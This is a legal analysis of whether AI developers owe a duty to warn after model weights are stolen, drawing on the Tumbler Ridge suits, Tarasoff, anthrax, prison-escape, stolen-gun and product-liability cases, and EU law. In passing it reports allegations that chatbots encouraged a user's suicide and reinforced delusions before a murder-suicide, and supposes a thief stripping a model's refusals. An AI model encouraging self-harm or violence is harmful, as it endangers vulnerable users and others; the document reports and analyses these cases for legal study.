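By early December 2026, no judge had ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge case. In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law protecting users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. That finding makes it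 somewhat harder for the company to argue that privacy law prevented it from calling the police, although the judge was deciding only whether the public could read the logs.

### Lior's narrow duty

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks courts should recognize a limited duty for AI companies to protect or warn. One of her reasons is that a therapist who warns a victim breaks a confidence that professional ethics and the law of evidence protect, whereas a general-purpose chatbot company has weaker confidentiality obligations. A duty to warn would also let courts ask ordinary negligence questions about what people at the company knew and did, and avoid some of the difficult argument over whether AI software is a defective product.

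She would begin with conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. She considers OpenAI's case relatively straightforward because its systems flagged the messages and employees then read them. Her other example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

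Lior has substantial doubts. Even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and a company's moderators have less expertise. Violent talk is common online, so a company with millions of users would report many harmless people. A broad duty could push companies to monitor private conversations more closely and give governments access to what they found. It could also lead a company to stop monitoring so that it never learned anything it had to report, though Lior expects courts to reject that kind of deliberate ignorance. In many cases, nobody could say whom the company was supposed to warn.

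### A thief is not a patient

Some of these difficulties are smaller when the danger is a stolen model, but there is almost no special relationship. Poddar was a patient. Van Rootselaar was at least an account holder, and OpenAI could read her messages and close her account, which gives her victims some basis for arguing that a special relationship existed. An intruder who copies weights has no agreement with the developer and usually tries to stay unknown to it.

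A hospital that paid to use the model might claim its own relationship with the developer, but being a company's customer is very different from depending on it for protection against criminals.

A warning about stolen weights can be useful even if it doesn't identify the thief. Tatiana needed to know that Poddar was the man to avoid, but a software maker can fix a flaw without knowing who might exploit it. However, Poddar had said what he meant to do, while the developer lacks evidence of the thief's intent. The thief might be planning attacks on hospitals, but might also be a rival who wants to study the model or an intelligence service that wants to spy with it. A court that required a serious threat of violence would not find one in the theft alone.

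The developer does know precisely what was taken, because it still has the original. It can consult its safety tests and run the model again to find out what kinds of attack the copy could assist. This puts it in a better position than a therapist, who has to guess whether an angry patient will act. The developer can measure much of the danger and has to guess only about the thief's plans. Lior's objection that companies lack the expertise to predict violence is much weaker if the developer's own tests show that the model can break into hospital systems.

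Privacy is also a weaker objection here than in Tarasoff. A company can look for an intruder on its own computers without reading customers' conversations, and a warning that a model has been stolen need not accuse any user. The thief has no right to secrecy about the theft. The developer may have other reasons for silence, such as an ongoing investigation, but they do not resemble a therapist's promise of confidentiality to a patient.

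The lack of a named victim remains a large problem in California because of *Thompson*. Tumbler Ridge at least involved one town, although its plaintiffs may also have trouble showing that they were identifiable to OpenAI in June 2025. A stolen model could help criminals attack almost any organization with a computer. The family's best reply would be that the developer did not need to identify the patient, or even the hospital, if it knew which software was vulnerable and who maintained it. The developer could then have given a practical warning, but the argument that the software's makers are the victims is weak.

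*Tarasoff* is a useful precedent for protecting strangers, but the family would have a weak claim if it relied on that case alone. The exception for people who create a risk is still the better argument because it does not require the developer to have a relationship with the thief.

### What a ruling on Tumbler Ridge would settle

The plaintiffs' first victory, if they get one, will probably be a ruling that their complaints can go forward. If the judge accepts that OpenAI's relationship with a user resembles a therapist's with a patient, the decision will not cover a thief whom the developer never dealt with, but it could still help the family on other points. A ruling that students could sue even though the shooter had not named them to OpenAI would weaken the objection from *Thompson*. An AI company would also find it harder to call itself a mere bystander once its employees had assessed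 a specific danger.

Even then, the duty might not cover the family's complaint. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain that OpenAI did not call the police. The developer in the invented case did tell a federal agency about the theft, and the family complains that it told nobody else. A court could hold that OpenAI should have called the police and also that a developer that alerts the authorities has done enough.

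The plaintiffs could instead win because of what ChatGPT told the shooter, which Judge Corley has described as a "central issue". If a court held that ChatGPT's responses had increased the danger, the victims would not need the comparison with therapists, and their success would support the family's argument that a developer must guard against risks it has helped to create. The developer would answer that a chatbot talking to a future killer on its maker's computers is very different from a model that sat in storage until somebody stole it.

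If the plaintiffs suing OpenAI lost, the effect on the family's claim would depend on the reason. A decision to send the cases to Canada would not settle the duty question. A finding that OpenAI had no special relationship with its user would hurt the family only a little, because a developer's connection with a thief is already weaker than its connection with a user. The family should worry more about a ruling that an AI company cannot owe a duty to so large and indefinite a group, since stolen weights put many more people at risk than the population of a town. If the plaintiffs lost because they could not prove that the police would have stopped the shooting, the duty question could remain open.

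Other courts would also be free to disagree, since a federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's own courts. The judge may instead decide that British Columbia's law, rather than California's, governs the claims.

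## What have courts decided about dangerous things that were stolen or escaped?

Courts have often decided who pays when something dangerous leaves its keeper's control. Most of the cases concern how well the keeper guarded it, so they bear on the security claim. A few also concern what the keeper should have said after it was gone.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, inhaled the spores and died. His widow, Maureen, sued the United States and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organization. She alleged that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory in Maryland that had been missing samples since as early as 1992, and that both defendants had guarded their anthrax badly.

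The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unidentified thief, which is roughly what an AI developer would argue. A federal appeals court was unsure how Florida law treated this argument, so it sent the state's highest court a two-part question. Does a laboratory that handles ultrahazardous materials owe the public reasonable care to prevent their theft and spread? If not, does it owe a duty once such materials have a history of going missing and it fails to respond reasonably?

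In the Florida Supreme Court's *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), four of the five judges who took part answered yes to the first part of the question. In Florida, people whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily owe a duty to those inside it, and the greater the danger, the more care they must take. The majority also relied on section 302B of the Second Restatement, under which conduct can be negligent because it exposes someone to an unreasonable risk of another person's crime. The official comment applies this to people whose own acts created a high degree of such risk and to people with a special responsibility to the victim. The majority adopted the trial judge's view that owning and handling lethal organisms created that high degree of risk, so Maureen Stevens did not need to show a special relationship.

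The government argued that weak security was only nonfeasance. The majority disagreed because the failure to secure the anthrax had allegedly put Robert Stevens in a worse position than before. It quoted a treatise's example of a train driver who fails to blow the whistle, an omission that courts treat as careless operation of the train.

Since a whistle is a warning, the patient's family could use this example to argue that keeping quiet after a theft is a careless way to run a business that makes dangerous models. The developer would answer that the train driver is still driving the train, whereas somebody else is running the stolen copy.

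*Stevens* does not settle that argument, because it recognized a duty to secure the anthrax, not a duty to warn anyone that it was missing. Having answered the first part of the question, the majority did not reach the second, which concerned responding to earlier losses. The Eleventh Circuit confirmed this in *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009) when it returned the case to the trial court. Even if the majority had answered yes to the second part, it might have required only better security, not a warning.

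The majority stressed that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was out of the lab's control. That is a good reason to require security, but it also implies that a warning would have been of little use. Software makers could act on a warning, so in this respect the argument for warning is stronger with stolen weights than with anthrax.

A court outside Florida could also limit *Stevens* to materials as deadly as anthrax. Few people have an everyday use for anthrax spores, but a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. This distinction would matter less in Florida, because the zone-of-risk test applies to negligence claims generally.

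Maureen Stevens never had to prove her allegations at trial. The United States argued in a July 2011 motion that a federal immunity barred her claim if the killer was Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI had blamed, and that she could not prove careless security had caused the death if the killer was unknown. ProPublica's *Government Settles Case Brought by First Anthrax Victim for $2.5 Million* reports that the government settled without admitting fault, shortly before the judge was due to rule. Genetic tests had linked the spores to a flask under Ivins's control, but as many as 219 people had had access to material from it. The hospital patient's family might not even have evidence comparable to those tests.

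### The prison whose siren did not work

The closest precedent on silence involves escaped prisoners. On 6 September 1981, seven inmates serving life terms for murder broke out of the Kansas State Penitentiary. One wore a stolen guard uniform. Prison officials had known it was missing but had not told the guards. The inmates took over a watchtower, armed themselves with the guns inside, and went over the wall at about 8:30 a.m.

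Guards saw the prisoners escape but could not raise the alarm, because the siren had been broken for years and the telephones were busy. At about 9:00 the prison called the county sheriff's office. The dispatcher did not call the next county, and tried to send a wider alert on a computer that was down. Half an hour later Douglas Cansler, the only police officer on duty in a town ten miles away, chased a car that had passed another vehicle illegally. He did not know that the escapees were in it. They shot him three times with a rifle taken from the prison watchtower.

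In *Cansler v. State* (1984), the Kansas Supreme Court let the plaintiff sue the state for failing to warn of an escape as well as for failing to confine the inmates. The court held that once prison officials knew of a major escape, they had a duty to alert residents by a siren, a news release or some other method, and to tell the surrounding police promptly. It added that any staff member who could use a telephone could have given the warning.

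This decision would help the family in two ways. First, like *Tarasoff*, it suggests that a single report to the authorities, such as the developer's report to a federal agency, may not be enough. The prison had told the sheriff within about half an hour and said that it had also notified the state highway patrol, yet the judges still let Cansler's claim go forward. Second, the court required a warning to the whole area even though nobody could have predicted whom the escapees would attack. Four years earlier, the majority in *Thompson* had thought such a warning nearly useless.

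However, the duty in *Cansler* came from custody. The court relied on section 319 of the Second Restatement, which applies to someone who takes charge of a person likely to hurt others. The developer had charge of a model, not a person, and never had charge of the thief. The family would have to argue that the keeper of a dangerous thing is in the same position as the keeper of a dangerous person, because each knows what has escaped and may be the first to know it is gone. That argument is reasonable, but accepting it would extend *Cansler* considerably.

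The danger in Kansas was also local and easy to understand. A working siren would have alerted people within a mile or so, and they would have known to lock their doors. A thief can use a stolen model against a hospital on another continent, and the hospital needs to know more than that the model was stolen. But the Kansas prison had minutes to act, while the developer in the invented case had fifty days.

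The required response also depends on how dangerous the escaped person or thing is. The Kansas judges contrasted armed murderers with a forger who walks away from a work camp. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to announce much less after the theft of an obsolete model than after the theft of one that can hack into hospital computer systems.

Later rulings have made it harder to sue Kansas over escapes. In *Keiswetter v. State* (2016), a minimum-security inmate ran away from a work crew, entered Helen Keiswetter's house and fatally injured her. The Kansas Supreme Court held that the state was immune under a statute protecting governments from claims about how they provide police protection. Her son claimed only that the prison had let the man escape, and the court noted that *Cansler* had put failure to warn outside this immunity. But it also approved the earlier *Beck* decision,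 which applied the immunity to claims of both poor policing and failure to warn after a gunman killed two people at a university hospital.

These rulings would not protect a private AI developer, because the immunity covers only governments and their employees. But they make *Cansler* a weaker precedent, since the court in *Keiswetter* only assumed that the state owed a duty.

### When a thief's crime breaks the chain

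A developer that owes a duty can still argue that the thief's crime was a *superseding cause*, an event that breaks the legal connection between its carelessness and the harm. Section 448 of the Second Restatement supports this argument when a defendant's carelessness merely gave a criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that somebody might take it. Under section 449, the crime does not break the connection if the likelihood of such a crime was one reason the defendant's conduct was careless.

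The New York Court of Appeals' *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) shows how the exceptions work. Two fifteen-year-olds with summer jobs at a high school took magnesium powder and potassium nitrate from an unlocked laboratory and dropped bags of the chemicals out of a window into some bushes. An eight-year-old found the bags, thought the powder was sand, and played with it and some matches. The powder exploded and burned him. The school board argued that the theft relieved it of responsibility, but the court held that it did not, because the reason to lock up the chemicals was to stop children from taking them.

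The school's own safety rules required a locked cabinet, which helped show that it recognized the danger. A plaintiff could use a developer's published security policy against it in the same way. In an older New York case, quoted in *Kingsland v. Erie County Agricultural Society*, boys stole explosive caps and the court ruled against the victim. The caps were packed in tins and hidden inside wooden boxes, and although the chest that held them was open, the judges thought nobody should have expected the theft.

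Gun owners have also had mixed results in court. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), Sharon Kask had let her partner keep about thirty guns in her basement. His adult son had a key to the house, and she knew that he had a history of violence and mental instability. The screws on the gun cabinet's lock were exposed, so anyone could remove them. The son took a handgun and fatally shot a police officer. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Kask owed the officer a duty to make sure the guns were properly secured. She had admitted that a stolen gun was dangerous in the wrong hands, and the judges concluded that the risk was not only foreseeable but "actually foreseen".

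The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire reached the opposite result in *Jones v. Secord* (2011). Michael Woodbury broke a window at his grandfather's locked hunting camp, took an unloaded handgun hidden under a water-heater platform, and murdered three people. Woodbury also had a record of violence, but the judge distinguished *Jupin* because he had not had permission to enter the camp for several years, and rejected the security claim. The First Circuit affirmed in *Jones v. Secord* (2012), finding neither a particularized risk nor enough foreseeability to justify an exception to the usual rule about other people's crimes.

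It seems to matter a great deal whether the thief already had access. The *Jupin* judges quoted a 2000 article by McClurg, who found that courts were split over stolen guns but that almost all the decisions favoring victims involved a thief from the owner's household. A disgruntled engineer who walks out with a copy of the weights resembles the son who had a key. A foreign intelligence service that breaks in through an unknown software flaw is closer to Woodbury, who broke in through a window, although a developer has far more reason to expect burglars than the owner of a hunting camp does.

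Courts have often been more lenient with car owners, even careless ones, than with gun owners. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a woman who had left her car unlocked with the key in the ignition. A thief took the car and hit a motorcyclist. The court reasoned that even if she should have foreseen the theft, she had no reason to think the thief would drive badly.

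In *Cansler*, the Kansas Supreme Court described two Louisiana decisions issued on the same day in 1956. Louisiana had to pay when an escaped convict shot a woman with a revolver stolen from a prison employee, but not when another escapee stole a car and carelessly drove it into the plaintiffs.

A car thief usually wants transport and doesn't intend to crash. The family would say the stolen weights are more like the revolver, because a criminal who steals a hacking model probably wants to hack with it.

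Superseding cause should be less of a problem for the silence claim than for the security claim. Under section 448, a court asks what the defendant should have realized at the time of its careless conduct. A developer that stays silent already knows that a criminal has the model, whereas theft was only a possibility when it failed to secure the model. Section 449 also fits the silence claim, since the main reason to warn anyone is that the thief, or someone else who obtains the copy, may use it for a crime. The developer would find it hard to call that crime a surprise, so it would do better to argue that it had no duty to speak.

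### Applying the cases to stolen weights

Ramakrishnan applies *Stevens* and section 449 directly to AI. In his hypothetical, a developer fails to protect a stored model against its own staff, and one of them steals it and uses a highly dangerous ability to kill many people. He argues that product liability would not apply, because the developer has not sold or distributed the model, but that negligence would. He acknowledges that judges sometimes make an exception for criminal misuse, but he thinks they often decline to do so when somebody steals a dangerous object from the defendant, at least if the harm is very severe and highly foreseeable.

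Ramakrishnan's hypothetical favors the victims because the thief is an employee and many people die. The argument is weaker for an outside attack that shuts down one hospital, given the result in *Jones v. Secord*. The hypothetical also concerns careless storage, so it supports the security claim but does not establish any duty to speak after the theft.

### Failing to report a stolen gun

In *Jones v. Secord*, Gail Jones, who represented the estate of one of the murdered men, argued that Woodbury's grandfather should have reported the theft before the killings. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire rejected the argument because the evidence showed that he did not know about the theft until after the killings. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a gun owner who knows of a theft must report it.

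The court was strict about what counted as knowledge. On 28 June, four days before the murder, a woman who visited the camp noticed the door ajar, sheets over the windows and a stereo playing. She testified that she did not realize there had been a burglary until she returned on 3 July. If a court treated a developer's unexplained network traffic the same way, the developer could be liable for silence only after someone at the company understood what the signs meant. That rule would be narrower than section 321, which also covers what a person "should realize".

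New Jersey's legislature has gone further for assault firearms. Section 2C:58-12 of the state's criminal code makes the registered owner of such a gun civilly liable for damage resulting from a crime committed with it, unless the gun was stolen and the owner told the police within 24 hours of learning of the theft.

This law comes very close to creating a statutory claim for silence. The victim does not have to prove that the owner stored the gun carelessly, or that a prompt report would have prevented the crime. A similar law for model weights would remove several of the family's hardest problems and give developers a clear reporting deadline, which ordinary negligence law does not.

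But a law copied exactly from New Jersey's might not help the family in the invented case. The developer told a federal agency on the day it discovered the theft, and it would owe the family nothing if that counted as a report to the police. Such a law would also leave companies a reason not to look for thefts, because the 24 hours start only when they actually know of one. And a judge might infer from New Jersey's statute that ordinary tort law imposes no such liability, since the legislature had to create it for one small group of guns.

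### Liability without carelessness

Under *strict liability*, even a careful defendant must pay for harm. Courts apply this rule to a few activities that remain unusually dangerous despite every reasonable precaution, such as blasting with dynamite. Courts once called these activities ultrahazardous and now call them abnormally dangerous.

In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Insurance* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storehouse outside Anchorage and then blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the storehouse were strictly liable. It decided that the thieves' crime did not break the chain of causation, because it is not extraordinary for thieves to destroy the evidence.

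If courts treated storing a dangerous model like storing explosives, the developer's silence would matter much less, because the family would not need to prove that the developer had a duty to warn or that its security was poor. They would still have to show that the criminals used the stolen model and that the attack led to the patient's death.

*Yukon Equipment* is an imperfect precedent because the explosives exploded where the companies had stored them. *Jupin* may be a closer comparison because the thief carried the weapon away. In that case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to impose strict liability for keeping unloaded guns at home. Justice Wells, dissenting in *Stevens*, thought strict liability was the right framework for anthrax, but he would have limited it to people the laboratory should have recognized as likely to be harmed, rather than the general public. Under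 his approach, the family might not have to prove carelessness, but they could lose because the developer had no particular reason to think of this patient.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls for strict liability for advanced AI. He argues that guardrails will always be imperfect and that juries should not have to decipher current research to decide what was reasonable. He admits that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not stolen data or financial loss. He also proposes liability for companies that host a model and people who use it. After a theft the developer might be doing neither, so the proposal would also have to cover storing a model to reach the developer.

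According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is difficult to prove when nobody can trace what happened inside the model, because the victim must link the injury to the developer's carelessness. Strict liability would remove that burden, so the victim would also not have to show what people would have done with a warning.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability, even when it is limited to abnormally dangerous abilities. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous, and he expects more and more companies to build models with such abilities. He also thinks it would be hard to define which abilities count, since finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. His main objection is that developers do not receive all the benefits their models bring to society, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold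 useful abilities. Weil responds that governments should subsidize the beneficial work directly.

The objection about withheld benefits is weaker after a theft. A criminal's copy brings society little benefit, and a developer that feared paying for thefts could improve its security instead of making its model less helpful to customers. It might still decide not to build the model, but that seems less likely.

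The effect of strict liability on disclosure is harder to predict. A developer that had to pay for every attack would want to prevent attacks, and a warning is one way to do that. But victims who never learned of the theft could not collect. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of causation is even more costly for a company to create under strict liability than under negligence. A developer that expected the thief's attacks to be hard to trace could therefore have more reason to stay silent under strict liability, unless courts also punished the silence. They could do so through punitive damages, which are meant for especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan expects evidence of a company's culpability to keep raising awards even where victims no longer have to prove carelessness.

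## Do product-liability warning duties cover a model the thief never bought?

Manufacturers have the best-established duty to warn in American law. It does not require a special relationship, and its rules are more detailed than those in the cases on therapists or escaped prisoners. The patient's family could rely on the manufacturer's duty if the stolen model counts as a product the developer sold.

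The basic rule, from section 2(c) of the products liability volume of the Third Restatement (1998), is that a product has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out made it not reasonably safe. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most courts judge missing warnings by a standard of reasonableness, which brings these claims close to negligence despite product liability's reputation for being strict.

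Section 2(c) concerns the product as it was at the time of sale, and the theft came later. At most, the section could have required the developer to warn its customers that someone might steal the weights, but that warning would not have helped anyone on day 10.

### Warnings after the sale

Section 10 covers dangers that a seller learns about after the sale. It makes the seller liable for harm caused by its silence if a reasonable seller would have warned, even if the product had no defect when sold. The family would have to meet all four of the section's conditions.

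1. The seller has learned, or ought to have learned, of a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Sharkey quotes the first condition and concludes that AI developers who test a model before release and write up the results cannot then ignore whatever emerges later. The other three conditions narrow the duty. The drafters added them because they thought an unlimited duty would be an unacceptable burden on sellers, who may have to trace thousands of old customers. Some states do not recognize a post-sale duty at all.

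If we set aside whether there was any sale, the developer in the invented case meets the first condition from day 10, because it knows what the model can do and that an intruder has a copy.

The second condition is easier for the family to meet than the rule in *Thompson*, because it depends on who would receive the warning rather than who would be hurt. Although the developer could not have identified the patient, it could have identified the companies that make widely used hospital software. Those companies did not know about the theft because it was secret.

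Large software companies have staff who receive security reports, so the developer could have reached them. If it had described a flaw the model had found, fifty days might have been enough to write a fix.

On the fourth condition, sending the messages would have cost almost nothing. The developer would point to other drawbacks, such as alerting the thief or disrupting an investigation, and a jury would weigh those against the risk to hospitals.

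The family therefore has a respectable argument on every condition, provided that "the product" in the first one includes the thief's copy.

### Warning users to protect other people

The fact that the patient never used the model does not prevent a product claim. Sharkey traces the modern rule to *MacPherson v. Buick*, the 1916 New York decision that let people sue a carmaker they had no contract with, and notes that it opened the way for suits by injured pedestrians as well as drivers. AI cases are starting to include claimants who, like those pedestrians, did not use the product. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at other people's request. Her claims include strict liability for failure to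 warn, and she has sued only the company that made the tool, not the users who requested the images.

Being allowed to sue does not mean that a warning would have helped. A warning about weak brakes protects pedestrians because the driver who reads it does not want to hit anyone. Warning a criminal that a hacking model can break into hospitals protects nobody, and might even make the model more attractive to him. Warning the developer's honest customers could not have protected the patient either, unless they included the hospital or its software suppliers.

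Under the official comments to section 2(c), a seller may sometimes have to warn people other than buyers and users, if it should know that those people are in a position to reduce the risk. Software makers fit that description well. But the comments only extend the list of people a seller must warn, and a developer that sold nothing is still not a seller.

### A model that nobody sold

Section 1 of the same Restatement volume applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Ramakrishnan therefore treats three hypothetical cases in which the developer has put nothing on the market as matters for negligence law alone. In the first, an employee steals the weights. In the second, the developer loses them to a foreign adversary while taking them to a government agency for secret safety testing. In the third, the developer lends a copy to an outside tester without discovering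 that the tester employs a thief.

Courts have stretched the idea of distribution before, for example by applying product liability in some states to businesses that lease or lend goods. Ramakrishnan answers that those businesses were all part of a commercial chain of distribution. He also worries that if releasing a model for free counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built an application on it could be liable for its defects, because product liability usually reaches everyone in the chain. That worry carries less weight in a theft case, where the only people further down the chain are the thief and anyone who gets the copy from the thief. The main difficulty is that a company does not distribute a model by having it stolen.

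Ramakrishnan's theft example assumes that the developer had not sold the model. Many models worth stealing already have paying customers, and the family would argue that a developer that charges for access is in the business of selling the model. To succeed, the family would have to show that paid access counts as the sale of a product and that an injury from the stolen copy counts as an injury from that product.

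### A test from stolen insulin

A physical product makes the second obstacle easier to judge. In February 2009, thieves in North Carolina stole a truck carrying about 129,000 vials of Levemir, an insulin made by Novo Nordisk, and some of the vials later turned up for sale. Insulin that gets too warm can stop working. The Food and Drug Administration published the lot numbers and told patients not to use vials from those lots.

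The stolen vials had the same contents as millions that Novo Nordisk had sold, but it would be odd to say that the vials sold to other people harmed a patient who injected a spoiled stolen one. The stolen vials spoiled because of what happened to them after the theft. Selling identical goods does show that the company was in the business of selling insulin, which section 1 requires, but section 1 also requires that the company sold or distributed the specific product that was defective.

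Courts have been reluctant to hold a maker liable for a criminal's interference even when it sold the product that caused the injury. Diane Elsroth died in 1986 after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York ruled for the companies that had made and sold the capsules because it did not consider the tamper-resistant packaging defective. The family's claim was about how the product was protected, so it resembles the claim over the developer's security more than the claim over its silence. Still, the hospital patient's family lacks the sale that Elsroth's family could rely on.

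A model differs from insulin in a way that helps the family, because every copy of the weights is identical and the danger comes from an ability the developer trained into all of them. If a court defined the product as the model rather than a particular copy, the developer would have sold the product that caused the harm.

But customers of the paid service bought access to the model with the developer's safeguards around it, while the thief took only the weights. The developer could argue that its product was the whole guarded service and that the weights alone were never for sale.

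The family would have a stronger case if the thief had got in through the service, for example by exploiting a flaw that let a paying customer download the weights. The family could then blame a defect in something the developer did sell. But that claim would be about bad security, and it would not establish that the developer had to warn anyone after the theft.

### When the criminal changes the product

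If a court did accept that the stolen copy was the developer's product, it would still have to decide whether the thief's removal of the model's refusals ended any duty to warn. The New York Court of Appeals considered a similar question in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Luis Liriano, a teenager working in a grocery store, injured his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its safety guard. New York law does not hold a maker liable for a defective design when a later owner substantially alters a safe machine. The court held that the maker could still have a duty to warn about the dangers of foreseeable alterations.

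*Liriano* would help the family because a developer can easily foresee that a thief will strip out a model's refusals. But the manufacturer in *Liriano* had sold the grinder, and its warning would have gone to the people operating it.

Sharkey draws a lesson from *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that equipment makers could have to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added later. She suggests that an AI company could likewise be liable for dangers introduced by others if it had reason to expect them, partly because it may be best placed to warn. After a secret theft, the developer is best placed to do so. But the rule in *DeVries* is narrower than Sharkey's lesson. The court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to products that required the dangerous part to work, whereas a hacking model works without a criminal retraining it.

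### Is an AI model a product at all?

The other obstacle is that product law traditionally covers tangible goods and excludes services. The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot. The company argued that strict product liability cannot apply to software because software is not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), the judge treated the app as a product only so far as the alleged defect came from its design.

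The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling also fits a stolen model poorly, because the mother complained about the design of an app that her son used, and the thief took the model's files, not the app.

Ramakrishnan calls the law unsettled. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, in litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California allowed product claims about particular design features, while a California state judge held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims continue.

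The next important answer on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service may come from San Francisco, where a judge brought together several suits against OpenAI on 3 February 2026 under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33 suits and the question was still central. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. It made a similar argument to a federal court in the Florida State University cases, saying that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

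One federal suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the suit includes a failure-to-warn claim. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the suit in April 2026, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a ruling about overlap with a state case, not about whether ChatGPT is a product. A decision on liability for the mother's death would be useful to the hospital patient's family because the patient, like the mother, was killed by someone else who had used a model.

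The reply based on paid access fails if the San Francisco judge accepts OpenAI's argument, because a developer that sells only a service has sold no product. Even if he rejects the argument, the family has to connect the service to the stolen copy.

Congress could settle the first of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would apply ordinary product standards to AI developers, including liability for failure to warn. According to National Law Review, individuals, groups of claimants and state or federal attorneys general could sue under it in federal court. The bill would also make *deployers*, the people and businesses that put an AI system to use, liable for harmful misuse. A thief might qualify as a deployer, but a judgment against an anonymous criminal is worth very little. The bill would help the family against the developer only if courts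 read its duties as covering a copy that the developer had never supplied to anyone. By adopting traditional product standards, the bill would probably also adopt their link to a sale.

### Europe's new product law

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Member states must write the directive into their own law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive that does not mention software still governs older products.

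Suppose the hospital in the example is in Lyon and the developer launched its model in Europe in January 2027. The patient's family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts take its warnings and instructions into account when deciding this. The thief's crime would not reduce the developer's liability, because under the Directive the maker of a defective product owes the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm.

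The developer would have a strong defense, however. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. The 1985 directive had a similar defense, which the EU's Court of Justice explained in *Veedfald* (2001), a case about a donated kidney ruined by a defective flushing fluid. The court held that the defense was mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process, a description that fits theft well.

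The family would again reply that the developer had placed the same model on the market as a paid service. This reply is stronger in Europe than in the United States, because European law no longer treats cloud access as merely a service. But the European Commission's general guide to product rules applies "placing on the market" to each individual item, not to a type of product. If courts apply that approach to software under the new Directive, selling subscriptions does not place the thief's copy on the market.

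The Directive's rules on updates look more promising at first. Manufacturers could previously defend themselves by showing that the defect did not exist when they released the product. That defense is no longer available if the defect comes from something within their control, whether software or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else, or if it makes or authorizes changes to the product. A developer therefore remains responsible for a model on its own computers long after launch.

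The developer has no such control over the stolen copy. It cannot send the copy an update and has not consented to anything the thief does with it. It lost control of that copy on day 1, nine days before it discovered the theft, so its silence falls entirely outside the period these rules cover.

If the thief alters the model, the Directive gives the developer another argument. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. They propose judging whether a modification is substantial by both the computing power used and the risk added or increased. Risk matters for stolen models because removing refusals may take little computing power and still make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg also point out that a developer that keeps the original model can test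 whether a harmful behavior was already there. In the invented case, this test might hurt the developer by showing that its training had produced the hacking ability.

Only the family could claim under the Directive. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. The Directive would not cover the hospital's recovery bill or the financial losses of the supplier and the investors.

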